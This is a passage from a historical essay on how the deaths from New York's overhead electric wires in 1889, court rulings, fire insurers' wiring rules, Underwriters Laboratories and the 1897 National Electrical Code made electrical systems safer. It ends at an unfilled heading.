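The contracts also made it expensive to switch off a wire that might be unsafe. Brush's president, W. L. Strong, complained to the commission that the city charged back a whole night's payment when a lamp was out for thirty or forty minutes, and two nights' payment when it was out for a whole night. If the board ordered a company to bury its wires, the contract form approved in March suspended payment for those streets until the lamps were working again and barred the company from claiming damages. A company that promptly repaired or buried its wires would therefore lose income as well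 as paying for the work.

### The deaths of 1889

On Monday 12 March 1888, a blizzard brought down poles all over New York. According to CUNY, live wires lay tangled in the snowdrifts, and linemen refused to climb up and mend them. Most of the electric companies shut off their current, and by evening the city had only gas and candles for light. The New York Tribune told the companies to stop evading the law. The Brush company threatened to leave the city if it had to bury its wires.

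Hugh Grant became mayor in January 1889 and promised to get the wires underground, but for most of the year he achieved little. Then the deaths came quickly. Writing to Edison on 22 October, Brown, the campaigner against alternating current, listed six people whom electric-light current had killed in New York since the start of September:

- Henry, the superintendent of the East River company
- Guiseppe Mazza, a fruit dealer
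- James Powers, a lineman for Brush
- John Beit, a lineman for the United States company
- Charles Erdmann, another lineman
- John Feeks, a lineman for Western Union

Feeks died on 11 October at the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets, in front of a lunchtime crowd. Telegraph wires normally carried too little voltage to kill, but one had touched a lighting wire somewhere in the tangle. His body hung there for more than an hour, with flames coming from his mouth and nostrils, while thousands of people watched.

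National death counts are less reliable. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reprinted a newspaper correspondent's list of 116 people killed by electric-lighting wires in the United States in nine years, including 25 in New York City in the last two. The correspondent said experts put the national total at 200 or more. But the list classified currents as "pulsating" and "alternating", as Brown did, so it may well have come from his side of the dispute. The same article reported the view of the Electrician, a trade journal, that interested parties had deliberately spread exaggerated reports. In his 1889 article, Edison plausibly attributed New York's high number of accidents to its having more wires per square mile than any other American city.

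On 9 October, two days before Feeks died, the board told the lighting companies to stop using their overhead wires until its expert certified them as safe. NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* records that Grant also proposed having the expert remove all badly insulated wires immediately, but that the board did not adopt the motion. Grant told its members that, to avoid being responsible for a death, he "would not care if all the electric lights in the city stopped".

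On 12 October, the day after Feeks died, the mayor ordered the commissioner of public works, Thomas Gilroy, to take the bad wires down. Two days later, the Brush and United States companies shut off their current on his orders. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) quotes a headline of the time reporting that more than a thousand electric lights were out.

### The injunction and the ruling

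Gilroy's men began cutting wires, and the Brush, United States and Mount Morris companies went to court. They argued that the board had caused the danger by arbitrarily refusing to let them repair the wires, and that Gilroy was taking down sound wires along with bad ones. Justice Andrews gave them most of what they wanted. He barred the city from removing poles or wires except where a subway was ready. Before touching a defective wire anywhere else, Gilroy had to describe the defect in writing and give the company a reasonable time to fix it.

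The wires remained dangerous while the city appealed. *The Deadly Wires*, in the Ann Arbor Register, reported on 7 November that a telephone wire had fallen across the streetcar track on Fourth Avenue after touching a lighting circuit. A horse stepped on it and burned to death. The shock threw the horse's driver into the gutter, and a police sergeant looking for the wire also received a shock.

In December three appeal judges reversed the order. Van Brunt, the presiding judge, held that companies whose equipment could kill any passer-by owed the public "the highest degree of diligence". A badly insulated live wire was a public nuisance that any citizen could remove without first warning its owner, because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". Justice Barrett added that requiring notice would "set a premium upon corporate negligence".

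The companies had a grievance, since the city had not built enough subways for Brush and the United States company and would not let them build to their own plans. Van Brunt accepted that they could keep safe overhead wires until the subways were ready, but he rejected their excuse about repairs. If the board had wrongly refused permits, they could have asked a court to order it to grant them, but they never tried. By their own account, the board had settled the dispute over repairs in August, two months before Feeks died. Van Brunt concluded that they had used the board's rules as an excuse to avoid spending the money. His conclusion is easy to believe, because the companies quickly got an injunction once the city threatened their own property.

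The ruling left the companies some protection. Gilroy could remove only what was dangerous, and if a company sued him, he would have to prove that the wire had been a nuisance. The city also could not destroy a whole system just because parts of it were faulty.

### Dark streets and exploding pavements

Gilroy's men went back to work, and the streets went dark again. *Electric Lighting*, an article that the *Otago Daily Times* reprinted from the paper *Money* in February 1890, reported that the men had chopped down "miles upon miles of wire" and that public electric lighting in New York had "utterly collapsed". Brush had dismissed all its men, about 500, and the city was preparing to return to gas.

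That was an exaggeration. The New York Evening Post saw no reason to expect a return to gas. According to the NYC Municipal Archives, a lighting bid from about 1899 still referred to streets lit by the Brush and United States companies. Brush's threat to leave was a bluff, or at least the company did not stay away for long.

Burying the wires moved high voltage out of reach of passers-by but created a new hazard. Gas from leaking mains seeped into the subways that held the wires, where a spark could set it off. According to the same reprinted article, one explosion in late December lifted several tons of pavement in a "geyser of flame", and the falling debris injured many pedestrians. Burying the wires safely therefore also required ventilation and better-maintained gas mains.

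Clearing the overhead wires took years. In November 1891 Gilroy cut down more than 20,000 feet of one company's wire from rooftops, though the buildings' owners had agreed to have it there. In the lawsuit that followed, *Electric Power Co. v. Mayor*, witnesses valued the wire at about 21 cents a foot, or some $4,200 in all. *Wired Cityscapes in New York City*, a page on the travel site Geographic Guide and not a strong source, dates the removal of Manhattan's last overhead wires to 1904, twenty years after the first law.

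Boston later took a more gradual approach than New York. A law of 1898 required it to clear overhead wires from two miles of street a year. *Document 42*, a Boston city report, lists the streets for one year, which totaled 10,615 feet, about 55 feet more than the law required. The target was modest, but the companies had the conduits and cable to meet it, unlike the companies facing New York's deadline in 1885.

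### Suing after an accident

Victims and their families could also sue for damages. They normally had to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant had caused the injury by failing to take the care the law required. For most activities, that was the care a reasonable person would take. But for high-voltage wires over a public street, Van Brunt required the "highest degree of diligence," a considerably higher standard that a company could not meet by doing what its competitors did.

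Evidence that a defendant had known of a danger could decide a case. In *Twist v. City of Rochester* (1899), an appeal over an accident with a fallen live wire, Ward reviewed the history of a patrol wire nearby. It had dropped into the street several times, and about sixteen months before the accident it had killed a horse. A few weeks before the accident it fell again, outside a shop. The shopkeeper, William Pauckner, burned off 100 feet of it and kept the piece, which the city never replaced. This history shows that little had been done to secure the wire properly after the horse's death, and a defendant with such a record could hardly claim that another fall was unforeseeable.

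Workers had a much harder time in court than passers-by, and five of the six people on Brown's New York list were workers. Employers had three defences against them:

- **Fellow servant:** an employer did not have to pay for an injury that one employee's carelessness caused to another.
- **Assumption of risk:** a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job had accepted it.
- **Contributory negligence:** a victim whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident, even slightly, recovered nothing.

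The best-known American authority for the first two was Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1842. Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver, lost his right hand when a switchman left a switch in the wrong position and the train ran off the track. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that the railway owed Farwell nothing, because a driver's wages already included compensation for the danger and employees could watch one another's conduct better than their employer could.

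If a worker at a Brush station had carelessly switched on a circuit while a Brush lineman was holding it, the fellow-servant rule would have protected the company. If bad insulation had been to blame instead, the lineman's family could have argued that the company had failed in its own duty to provide reasonably safe equipment, and the company could have answered that every lineman knew the insulation was bad. Feeks's family was in a better position to sue a lighting company because he worked for Western Union, so the people who maintained the lighting wires were not his fellow servants.

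Contributory negligence could still defeat a claim like theirs, because New York courts generally required the victim's side to prove that he had been careful, which was difficult if he had died. The industry was quick to blame victims. When another man died on 9 December in circumstances much like Feeks's, The Electric Age, a New York trade journal, wrote that his death was nobody's fault but his own and that "ordinary precautions" might have saved him. It asked readers to give the companies a fair chance, arguing that progress came only through "trial, death and disaster".

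Even families that won their lawsuits received little, because New York law limited damages for a death to $5,000 until a new state constitution abolished the limit in 1895. Brush's July bid covered about 375 lamps on overhead wires, and the company quoted 10 cents more per lamp per night for supplying them from subways. Supplying them all that way would have added about $13,700 a year, nearly as much as the maximum damages for three deaths. Brown's list includes only one Brush employee among that autumn's dead in New York, and his family might well have recovered nothing. The difference in price is only a rough guide to the difference in cost, but these figures suggest that companies paid for only a small share of the harm from deaths, and that damages alone would not have persuaded Brush to bury its wires.

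Engineers did not learn what to build from lawsuits either. The judges in the New York case agreed that wires must be "properly insulated", but none of them specified the material, its thickness or how to test it. Andrews had worried that the board's expert might never certify a perfectly safe wire. The courts did the most for safety in 1889 by letting the city switch off and remove dangerous equipment before it killed anyone else. The companies immediately lost their income from that equipment, without a victim's family having to prove anything.

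### Did any company act before it had to?

Edison tested a buried electrical system at Menlo Park before the state required anything of the kind. *Thomas Alva Edison* describes the system as having about 425 lamps. His values may have played a part in the decision, but he also had business reasons.

The arc-lighting companies offer no such example. Brush, the United States company and Mount Morris each had a different president, and all three companies sued to keep the city away from their wires. The United States company changed presidents between March and July 1889, from Eugene Lynch to Caleb Jackson, and was still among the plaintiffs that autumn. This is weak evidence, since little is known about either man's values, but the lawsuits look more like the result of a shared incentive than of three unusually callous people.

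Mount Morris started after the board's rules took effect, so it built its plant under those rules and the board's supervision. In July it bid 20 to 25 cents for most of its lamps, against Brush's 35, so a company could obey the board and still compete on price.

The inventors whose names were on the equipment had little control over any of this. The East River company lit its street lamps with the Thomson-Houston system. Elihu Thomson was cautious about transformers, but he did not hang or inspect East River's wires. The company's superintendent was among the dead.

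New York City reserved the right to award each street separately, to the company that bid the least per lamp. A company that chose to bury its wires and charged for the work could lose the street to a rival that left its wires on poles, and the people walking underneath would have been no safer. A more scrupulous president of a New York lighting company would still have faced this problem, which Edison largely avoided because he had his own district and his own customers.

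## How did fire insurers make wiring safer?

New York's fire insurers wrote rules for electric wiring in October 1881, three years before the state legislature ordered the wires underground and eight years before the city enforced the order. Wiring was an urgent concern for them because a fire policy generally paid out whatever had started the fire. When a shopkeeper put in arc lamps, the insurer took on a new danger under a policy it had already sold, at a premium it had set for gas lighting. The insurer had to pay for most of the damage if the wires burned down the shop, while lighting companies paid little when their wires killed a lineman.

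Insurers could also count fires. A large insurer covered thousands of buildings, some of which burned every year, and it had to find out what had happened before it paid. As early as May 1881, the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* described an accident that had "excited the apprehensions of insurance men".

The rules filled a single page, which survives as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. Every wire needed two coats of approved insulation and 50 per cent more conductivity than its lamps required. Wires for arc lamps had to be 8 inches apart, and wires for incandescent lamps 2½ inches. Arc lamps shed glowing bits of carbon, so each needed a glass globe closed at the bottom and, in mills and shop windows, a spark arrester on top. A building supplied from outside needed a switch where the current entered, to cut it off when the lights were not in use.

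The margin for conductivity guarded against overheating. The heat a wire gives off is proportional to its resistance and to the square of the current. Raising the conductivity by half cuts the resistance to two-thirds, so the wire gives off a third less heat with the same lamps. The owner could then add about 22 per cent more lamps before the wire gave off as much heat as one without the margin would with the original number.

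The rules spread quickly. *Introduction Of The Edison Electric Light* (2013), an online reprint from Dyer and Martin's authorised biography of Edison, dates their adoption in New York to 12 January 1882 and reports that boards in other districts then endorsed them. The January version was probably a revision, since the Board had described the October rules as open to additions. In London, the Pall Mall Gazette summarised the October rules in December 1881, in an article called *The Dangers of the Electric Light*. The article called for twice the margin for conductivity and urged British insurers to act if the local authorities would not. It also pointed out that without the outside switch, a fireman who touched a broken wire in a burning house could die.

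### From rule to repair

The Board required any owner who wanted electric light to apply for permission, stating the number and kind of lamps and where the current would come from. The owner also had to submit at least three feet of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. An inspector then checked the installation, which is why the Board insisted on wires that its surveyors could easily see. The Board approved satisfactory work in writing, and in May 1883 Edison wrote to ask for a copy of the form it used. If the work was unsatisfactory, the insurers could charge more or refuse cover until the owner repaired it.

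The New England factory mutuals, insurers owned by the mill owners they covered, left a fuller account of those last steps. Edward Atkinson became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, shortly before electric lighting arrived. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, Atkinson (1900) recalls that before then the mutuals' officers had inspected mills haphazardly, about once a year, and kept no tables of losses. He began quarterly inspections and sorted the company's past losses into ten classes of property. Fire losses had used up more than 60 per cent of the premiums in one class and only 10 per cent in another. He raised rates on the worst classes and, in his first two years, cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not be brought up to standard.

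The mutuals also learned much about how electricity started mill fires. By the late 1890s, the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* had reached a sixth edition, with notes explaining the danger behind each rule. Almost any generator could throw sparks hot enough to ignite cotton lint. The heat of an incandescent lamp resting against stored goods would eventually set them alight. The usual rubber and weatherproof insulation burned fiercely once it caught fire. Many wiremen ran wires across the mill yard by the easiest route, which put the wires in the way of ladders and hoses.

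The mutuals had no authority over the wiremen, who were not their customers, so they gave mill owners a clause to put in every electrical contract. The clause bound the contractor to follow the rules and use only fittings on the mutuals' approved list. A contractor who ignored the rules would be in breach of contract with the mill.

In 1878 Atkinson's company collected $366,000 in premiums on $43 million of insurance, or about 85 cents per $100. A mill with $80,000 of cover, the most the company would then give, paid about $680 a year. In an invented example, bad wiring gives that mill a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year, and $500 of rewiring would reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss from the wiring would fall from $400 a year to $40.

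An insurer that never inspects has to charge the same premium for good and bad wiring, so the owner saves nothing on insurance by rewiring. An insurer that inspects can charge $360 a year more for bad wiring, and the repair then pays for itself in about 17 months. The threat of cancellation gives the owner another reason to rewire. Atkinson understood that the mutuals had originally charged three-quarters of what stock companies (shareholder-owned insurers) asked for the same property. On that ratio, a mill owner whom the mutuals dropped would pay about $907 a year elsewhere, $227 more than before, even if the new insurer ignored the wiring.

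An insurer's refusal encourages repairs only if the owner can do something to reverse it. Atkinson once asked the president of a prosperous Boston fire insurance company whether he would cover cotton mills. The president joked that he would insure them "to burn up at a very low rate", but would not insure them against fire at any rate, so a mill owner could not get a policy from him by buying better hoses.

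### The Edison company's bulletins

The Edison Electric Light Co sent its agents a regular bulletin, and the first item in *Bulletin #1*, of 26 January 1882, was headed "The Fire Question". The company complained that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people", and that it would suffer for this until experience had proved its own system better. It expected the New York rules to become national.

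The complaint was reasonable, because insurers who could not yet tell a safe system from a dangerous one would treat all electric light as dangerous, and the makers of the safe one would lose sales. Edison therefore had a strong reason to help insurers tell them apart. According to his authorised biography, he and his associates helped the insurers' experts work out the rules, and other electric-light companies also cooperated. The finished rules were stricter for arc lighting than for his own system on wire spacing, globes and spark arresters.

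Edison's help in writing the rules is weak evidence of his character. He gave up little by helping, because the rules would also bind his competitors, and if they helped too, the decision does not distinguish him from them. He may not have got everything he wanted, though, since the October rules did not mention fuses, the protection he was then promoting.

The Edison company also followed government action on fire. Its *Bulletin #3*, in February, reported that the mill town of Fall River, Massachusetts, had banned overhead wires for electric light. It also told its agents about hearings in Rhode Island on a similar ban, where fires from arc lighting were discussed. Such bans would have hurt the arc companies without affecting Edison's buried mains.

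By the summer the insurers had become useful for publicity. In July, *Bulletin #12* printed a letter from the New York Board alongside the news that all the underground conductors for Pearl Street were in place. In December, *Bulletin #15* listed 78 deaths and 2,571 fires caused by gas. In an essay of March 1883, Edison complained about an anonymous pamphlet on fires from electric wires, which the gas interests had distributed all over New York. Far more buildings used gas than electricity, so neither publication showed which was safer.

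### William Merrill's laboratory

In 1881 the Board judged a wire from a three-foot sample and a certificate signed by the applicant's own electrician. That was a poor test, and it became worse as manufacturers brought out switches, sockets and cables that no inspector had seen before. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He proposed that it set up a laboratory to test equipment before people bought it, but the Boston Board declined.

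Merrill got his chance at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes miles of wiring behind walls of plaster and jute, a plant fibre that burns easily. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. Because of the danger, the fair's director, Daniel Burnham, strengthened the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The Chicago insurers brought in Merrill to examine the wiring and the fire alarms. They agreed to cover the fair at least partly because of his work.

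Afterwards, with money from insurers and some equipment manufacturers, Merrill opened a laboratory on the third floor of a fire-patrol station. It held a bench, a table, some chairs and a few measuring instruments, which Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, values at about $350 in total. Merrill had one helper and a clerk.

His first official report, dated 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos paper sold as "Noncombustible Insulation". He found that it was fireproof, as the maker claimed, but that it absorbed moisture and did not insulate. An electrician who trusted the name might have wrapped a live wire in it in a damp cellar. In 1895 the laboratory carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By then the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, was helping to fund it.

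Insurers needed to pass such results on to the people who bought and fitted the equipment. By 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, a set of rules that insurers and engineers had agreed on in 1897, came with a supplement listing approved fittings, so that wiremen would know in advance "just what will be approved". The factory mutuals revised their own list every quarter. Without a list, a contractor might learn that a switch was unacceptable only after installing fifty of them. The lists also gave manufacturers a reason to make safer switches, since one that failed the test could lose them customers wherever inspectors used the list.

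Listing a switch on the basis of a sample did not guarantee that later ones would be as good. In 1906 Merrill's organisation began putting labels on individual products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods still met the standard. It was issuing 50 million labels a year by 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

The organisation became financially separate from the National Board in 1917 and relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which created a conflict of interest. Manufacturers had to pay whether they passed or failed. This reduced the temptation to approve a bad product, though a laboratory that failed too many might still have lost business. In practice the organisation was fairly strict, and only about half of the products submitted around that time passed.

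Merrill is a good candidate for a founder whose character mattered. He took his idea to another city after his own employer rejected it. Later, he objected in writing when the National Board's press notices exaggerated how much it gave the laboratory each year, though the laboratory's need to look independent may also have been a reason. The authorised history credits him with a "founding vision". In his introduction to Brearley's book, Merrill wrote more modestly that in the early days he had no suspicion of what the laboratory would become.

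Somebody else would probably have tested electrical equipment if Merrill had not. The factory mutuals were already approving fittings, and an MIT professor, William Puffer, helped them with the notes to their rules. In the 1890s the crude generators that made acetylene gas for lighting began to explode and cause fires. Investigators in Boston and Atlanta, as well as Merrill's colleagues in Chicago, wrote conflicting reports on the hazard, and the National Board then concentrated the work in Chicago. Without Merrill, the country might have had several regional laboratories that disagreed, and might have waited longer for a single trusted label. Boston's refusal shows that insurers' incentives were not enough to guarantee a laboratory. But Chicago also had a world's fair to insure, so Merrill was not the only difference between the two cities.

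Atkinson's campaign for sprinklers is stronger evidence that character mattered. After becoming president, he decided that the mutuals could not survive unless mills installed automatic sprinklers. Some of his fellow insurers were sceptical and two were firmly opposed, but he told them that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". Twenty years later, nearly every mill the mutuals covered had them. This is his own account, and he relied on two manufacturers who had already installed sprinklers on their own initiative. Even so, he insisted on an expensive measure that colleagues with the same incentives did not want. Because he ran an insurer, his decision affected hundreds of mills, far more than a conscientious mill owner could have protected.

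### Did the rules reduce fires?

Nobody seems to have published the figures that would settle this, such as the number of electrical fires per thousand wired buildings before and after 1881. National fire losses are almost no guide to the safety of wiring, because they cover fires from every cause. Brearley reports that American losses rose by more than 1,000 per cent between 1865 and 1922, while the population rose by 200 per cent. Losses per person therefore nearly quadrupled, but Americans also had far more property to burn by 1922.

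The factory mutuals, which insured about $1 billion of property by 1900, had a better record. They could charge their members extra after a bad year, but between 1850 and 1900 they never needed to. This suggests that close inspection works, though the mutuals also chose their members carefully and made them install sprinklers, so good wiring can explain only part of their record.

Cities were also removing some of the same hazards. According to *Document 42*, roofs in central Boston had about 14,000 wire fixtures in 1894, and less than a tenth of them were left some five years later. The city's wire department reported that the danger of fire from wires was falling as the fixtures came down. Any decline in Boston's electrical fires in those years could have come from the insurers' rules, the city's work, or both.

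Better rules also could not stop people from altering their wiring after the inspector had gone. *Electrical Fire Hazards* (Day, 1918), a course by an official of the New England Insurance Exchange, describes a building whose original wiring was good. Somebody replaced its 16-candle-power lamps with 150-candle-power ones and kept the old wires. The branch circuits should have had 10-ampere fuses but had 30-ampere ones, which let the wires give off about nine times as much heat as the rules intended. Strips of lead bridged the main fuses. A fire there did $8,000 of damage. Day had also found ten-cent coins in place of fuses.

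Much of the praise for the insurers comes from people with an interest in praising them. Merrill's organisation held the copyright to Brearley's book and commissioned the 2016 history, which claims that the organisation's work has prevented "untold thousands of injuries and deaths" but does not explain how this is known. The same history admits that early fire testing helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Merrill's report on the asbestos paper was accurate about fire and moisture, but he had not tested what the dust did to people's lungs.

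Insurers also had less incentive to prevent fires than the official histories suggest. If an insurer keeps a tenth of each premium as profit, it earns $68 a year from the mill that pays $680. If fires then become half as common and competition halves the premium, it earns $34. A stock insurer gains from safer buildings while its rates stay high, but over the long run it may earn more in a country where fires are common and people fear them. Atkinson accused his profession of having run "a system of betting that bad risks will not burn". His mutuals had a weaker conflict of interest because the mills they insured owned them and received the money not spent on fires as dividends.

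Legal scholars still argue about how well insurers can do a regulator's job, and the dispute now extends to insuring AI companies. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often know more about risks than government agencies do because they collect data on claims. They also argued that insurers can charge careless customers more or require precautions before selling a policy. Competition should push insurers to do this well, since an insurer whose customers have fewer accidents can offer lower prices.

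Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less of this than the theory predicts. Insurers often lack the knowledge to make their customers safer, or have too little to gain from trying. An insurer that pays for research into safer equipment, for example, cannot easily stop its competitors from using the results.

Fire insurers in the 1880s and 1890s largely overcame that last problem by acting together. The mutuals shared the cost of inspections, and the National Board helped pay for Merrill's tests on behalf of the whole industry. Acting together had its own dangers, because in many cities associations of insurers also tried to hold their members to agreed prices. Electrical fires were an unusually easy risk for insurers to manage. They were frequent, they often left a visible cause, and a thicker wire or a proper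 fuse could prevent many of them cheaply. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument fits those conditions well. Insurers probably made wiring in mills and city buildings safer sooner than lawsuits or legislation would have, though nobody can say how much sooner.

Fire insurers had much less influence where they had nothing to lose. Their fire policies paid for burned buildings, but not for the deaths of linemen. At the end of the 1890s, the factory mutuals still recommended that wires in crowded generator rooms have a covering like that of the old "undertakers" wire, because it did not burn.

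## How did competing rule books become one national code?

Early in 1896, the factory mutuals' rules allowed 175 amperes through a No. 0000 copper wire (nearly half an inch thick) hidden inside a wall, while the National Board of Fire Underwriters allowed 218. A wire carrying 200 amperes would therefore pass one inspection and fail the other. The National Electric Light Association (NELA), the lighting companies' trade body, had a third rule book, and cities added their own requirements. The National Board wanted a switch as close as possible to where the current entered a building. For underground wires that often meant the cellar, but Boston's wire department ordered owners to remove cellar switches because firemen could not reach them.

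These conflicts appear in the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which met that March to agree on a single code. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) counts five incompatible American codes at the time. The organisers printed five sets of rules for comparison, but two of them were British. Including the rules of cities such as Boston and Pittsburgh would bring the American total to about five. The conflicting rules cost the lighting companies money. NELA's president, C. H. Wilmerding, complained that inspectors often told them to throw out a large stock of material that no longer met the rules.

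Insurers and electrical companies had already agreed on a common code once. In August 1890, delegates from fourteen insurance organisations met NELA's committee and the Edison, Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse companies at Cape May, New Jersey. Their joint bureau finished a code the next year, but its president never convened it again. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), which reprints an insurance official's account from about 1950, the insurers' inspectors formed the Underwriters' National Electric Association in 1893 and published their own code. William McDevitt, a Philadelphia inspector, had suggested inviting the lighting companies, but some of his colleagues objected. The insurers' rules also had the name before the conference had agreed on its code. In November 1896, Pierce and Richardson's *The National Electrical Code* was already explaining those rules to readers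 who knew nothing about electricity.

### The conference

The minutes show that a NELA committee called the 1896 meeting, though Earley credits Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia, with organising it. The committee's chairman, William Hammer, had been one of Edison's assistants at Menlo Park, and the delegates elected him to chair the conference too. About two dozen men came to New York for two days, among them an architect, telegraph and telephone engineers, insurers' inspectors, and engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse. The organisers had overlooked the factory mutuals, which insured about $700 million of property, so the delegates began by voting to admit the mutuals' chief inspector.

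They read the existing rules aloud, clause by clause, and argued about them, but left the drafting to a committee of seven. Three of its members represented insurers, including William Merrill, whose testing laboratory was then two years old. The other four represented the electrical engineers, the street railways, the architects and NELA. Earley writes that the committee sent its draft to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and met to finish it after receiving their comments.

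In 1897 the delegates voted unanimously to recommend the result. They could not commit the associations that had sent them, so each association then had to approve the code separately. The National Board of Fire Underwriters lists nine in its edition:

- three insurance bodies (the National Board itself, the factory mutuals and the Underwriters' National Electric Association)
- three professional societies (architects, electrical engineers and mechanical engineers)
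- two industry associations (lighting companies and street railways)
- the fire engineers' association

All nine approved it, according to the edition that the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies published.

### Three rules and their hazards

The code required a fuse wherever a thick wire fed a thinner one, unless the fuse on the thick wire was small enough to protect both. A fuse's rating could not exceed the current that the code's table allowed for the wire. For wires with rubber insulation, the table allowed 33 amperes for a No. 8 and 12 for a No. 14. If a No. 8 wire with a 30-ampere fuse fed a No. 14 wire with no fuse of its own, the thinner wire could carry two and a half times its limit indefinitely. It would then give off more than six times as much heat as it would at its limit, perhaps inside a wooden wall.

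This rule depended on fuses melting when they should, and many did not. C. J. H. Woodbury of the American Bell Telephone Company had heard of one marked 50 amperes that had carried 140 for more than six months. Another delegate had met an attendant at a Chicago plant who thought the "50" on a fuse meant fifty lamps. Some delegates wanted a special committee to study fuses. Arthur Kennelly, who had helped Harold Brown with his experiments at Edison's laboratory and was now an independent consultant, thought it pointless for a committee to try to invent a better fuse. He advised the conference to specify how quickly a fuse must melt at a given overload, and expected good manufacturers to meet the requirement.

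The code also kept transformers out of buildings other than power stations unless an inspector gave special permission. A transformer whose coils burned out could fill a building with smoke, and if it was oil-filled, the oil could boil over and catch fire. According to the mutuals' notes, people might also mistake the smoke for a fire and ruin the stock with water. A transformer given permission had to stand in a locked, fire-resistant enclosure, ventilated to the open air if possible. The rule did less to prevent shocks, because a faulty transformer outside could still send the street voltage indoors along the wires. William Brophy of Boston's wire department told the conference about two recent deaths in Massachusetts from bad transformer insulation.

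The third rule settled a long argument about conduits, the tubes that hold hidden wires. Inspectors had insisted on tubes with an insulating lining. Alfred Stone, the architect, said this tied his clients to "two or three patented articles" and made hidden wiring too expensive for many of them. Brophy had tested the linings and found they insulated much worse than the covering on ordinary wire. Merrill defended the linings, partly for the sake of argument. He argued that rough edges inside a plain iron pipe could cut a wire's covering as workmen pulled it through, and his records showed that current leaking into metalwork caused more burn-outs than anything else.

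Under the 1897 code, conduits were "merely" raceways, and builders could not rely on them for insulation. The wire needed its own rubber covering, and workmen had to finish the whole run of conduit before drawing any wire into it. They also had to connect the conduit's metal to the earth. If the covering failed on a circuit that was itself connected to the earth, a large current would then flow and melt the fuse, instead of a small one causing unnoticed smouldering.

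### How a voluntary code became compulsory

The code was not legally binding when it appeared, but insurers could make it expensive to ignore. PASS National, a safety-training organisation, reports that the National Board adopted it in place of its own rules. The mutual insurers' standard contract clause now named the National Electrical Code and required wiring contractors to follow it.

Pressure from insurers had limits. Brophy said that established contractors gave Boston little trouble, but other men wired buildings for less than it cost to do the work properly, told neither the insurers nor the city, and tried to hide what they had done. An insurer might learn of such a job only after a fire. A city could prosecute the wireman, and Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity, told the delegates that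 he would not put the rules "on a basis of 'Please, will you.'" He enforced Pittsburgh's wiring rules by ordinance and expected to add the conference's new ones to his inspectors' manual.

City councils could adopt the insurers' code almost unchanged because it left decisions on many exceptions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which could belong to an insurer or a city. By about 1950, according to an account reprinted by Mike Holt Enterprises, cities and other public bodies across the country had made the code their standard, although it still had no legal force of its own.

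A city's adoption of the code also mattered in court, because American courts generally treated the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, or at least as evidence of it. An injured person could therefore point to the exact rule a contractor had broken. Where no ordinance applied, the code could sometimes help show what careful electricians did, but a jury could disregard it. Even then, the code was more definite than New York's judges had been in 1889, when they demanded "properly insulated" wires.

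The Underwriters' National Electric Association maintained the code until 1911, when it dissolved and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over. The NFPA had grown out of meetings in the 1890s at which insurers tried to agree on sprinkler standards, and Merrill became its president in 1911, so the change left the insurers' people in a strong position. Four years later, *Standard Wiring for Electric Light and Power* (Cushing, 1915) still presented the rules as those adopted by the country's fire underwriters, though the chairman of the NFPA's electrical committee and NELA had both helped with the book. The Bureau of Standards drafted a separate National Electrical Safety Code for power lines and the people who worked on them.

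### Who controlled the code?

Equipment makers were full members of the 1890 bureau. In 1896 Stone argued that the new code's moral force would depend on whom the delegates represented, and a committee that included him proposed letting manufacturers speak but not vote on the rules. S. Dana Greene of General Electric sat on that committee and signed its report. Stone said that a manufacturer's representative, who must have been Greene, had argued as strongly as anyone for denying manufacturers a vote. The committee later revised its report, but the nine associations that recommended the finished code included no manufacturer.

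Greene was giving up less than it seems, because engineers with commercial interests could still take part through their professional society. Columbia University's *Crocker Champions Electrical Standards* describes Crocker, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' delegate, as a pioneer of commercial motors, and he had co-founded a company to make them. When a telegraph engineer praised him as independent of all the interests involved, "except incidentally", the delegates laughed.

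The lighting companies had a vote through NELA, though their representative on the drafting committee was Brophy, a city inspector. The companies sometimes opposed laxer rules. The Edison company in Boston didn't want thinner wires allowed, because customers kept adding lamps and then blamed the company when the light was poor. But General Electric wanted to let wires run hotter, which would save copper.

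The final table of wire capacities gives some idea of who prevailed. The mutuals had limited a No. 0000 wire to 175 amperes, based on a British rule that the current should warm a wire by no more than 18°F. Greene proposed 54°F, which would have allowed about 300 amperes, since heating rises roughly with the square of the current. The code allowed 312 amperes for weatherproof wire, but only where the wire ran in the open. Inside walls it permitted only rubber-covered wire, which it limited to 210 amperes. That was much less than General Electric had asked for and close to the National Board's existing limit of 218.

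That is one table, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The insurers had three of the nine associations and three of the seven drafters, and they employed many of the inspectors who would enforce the rules. They could not impose a code on their own, since they had been publishing one for years without getting everyone to accept it. No single company had a comparable position. The electrical workers' union, by then five years old, had no delegate.

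### Edison's friends and Edison's wires

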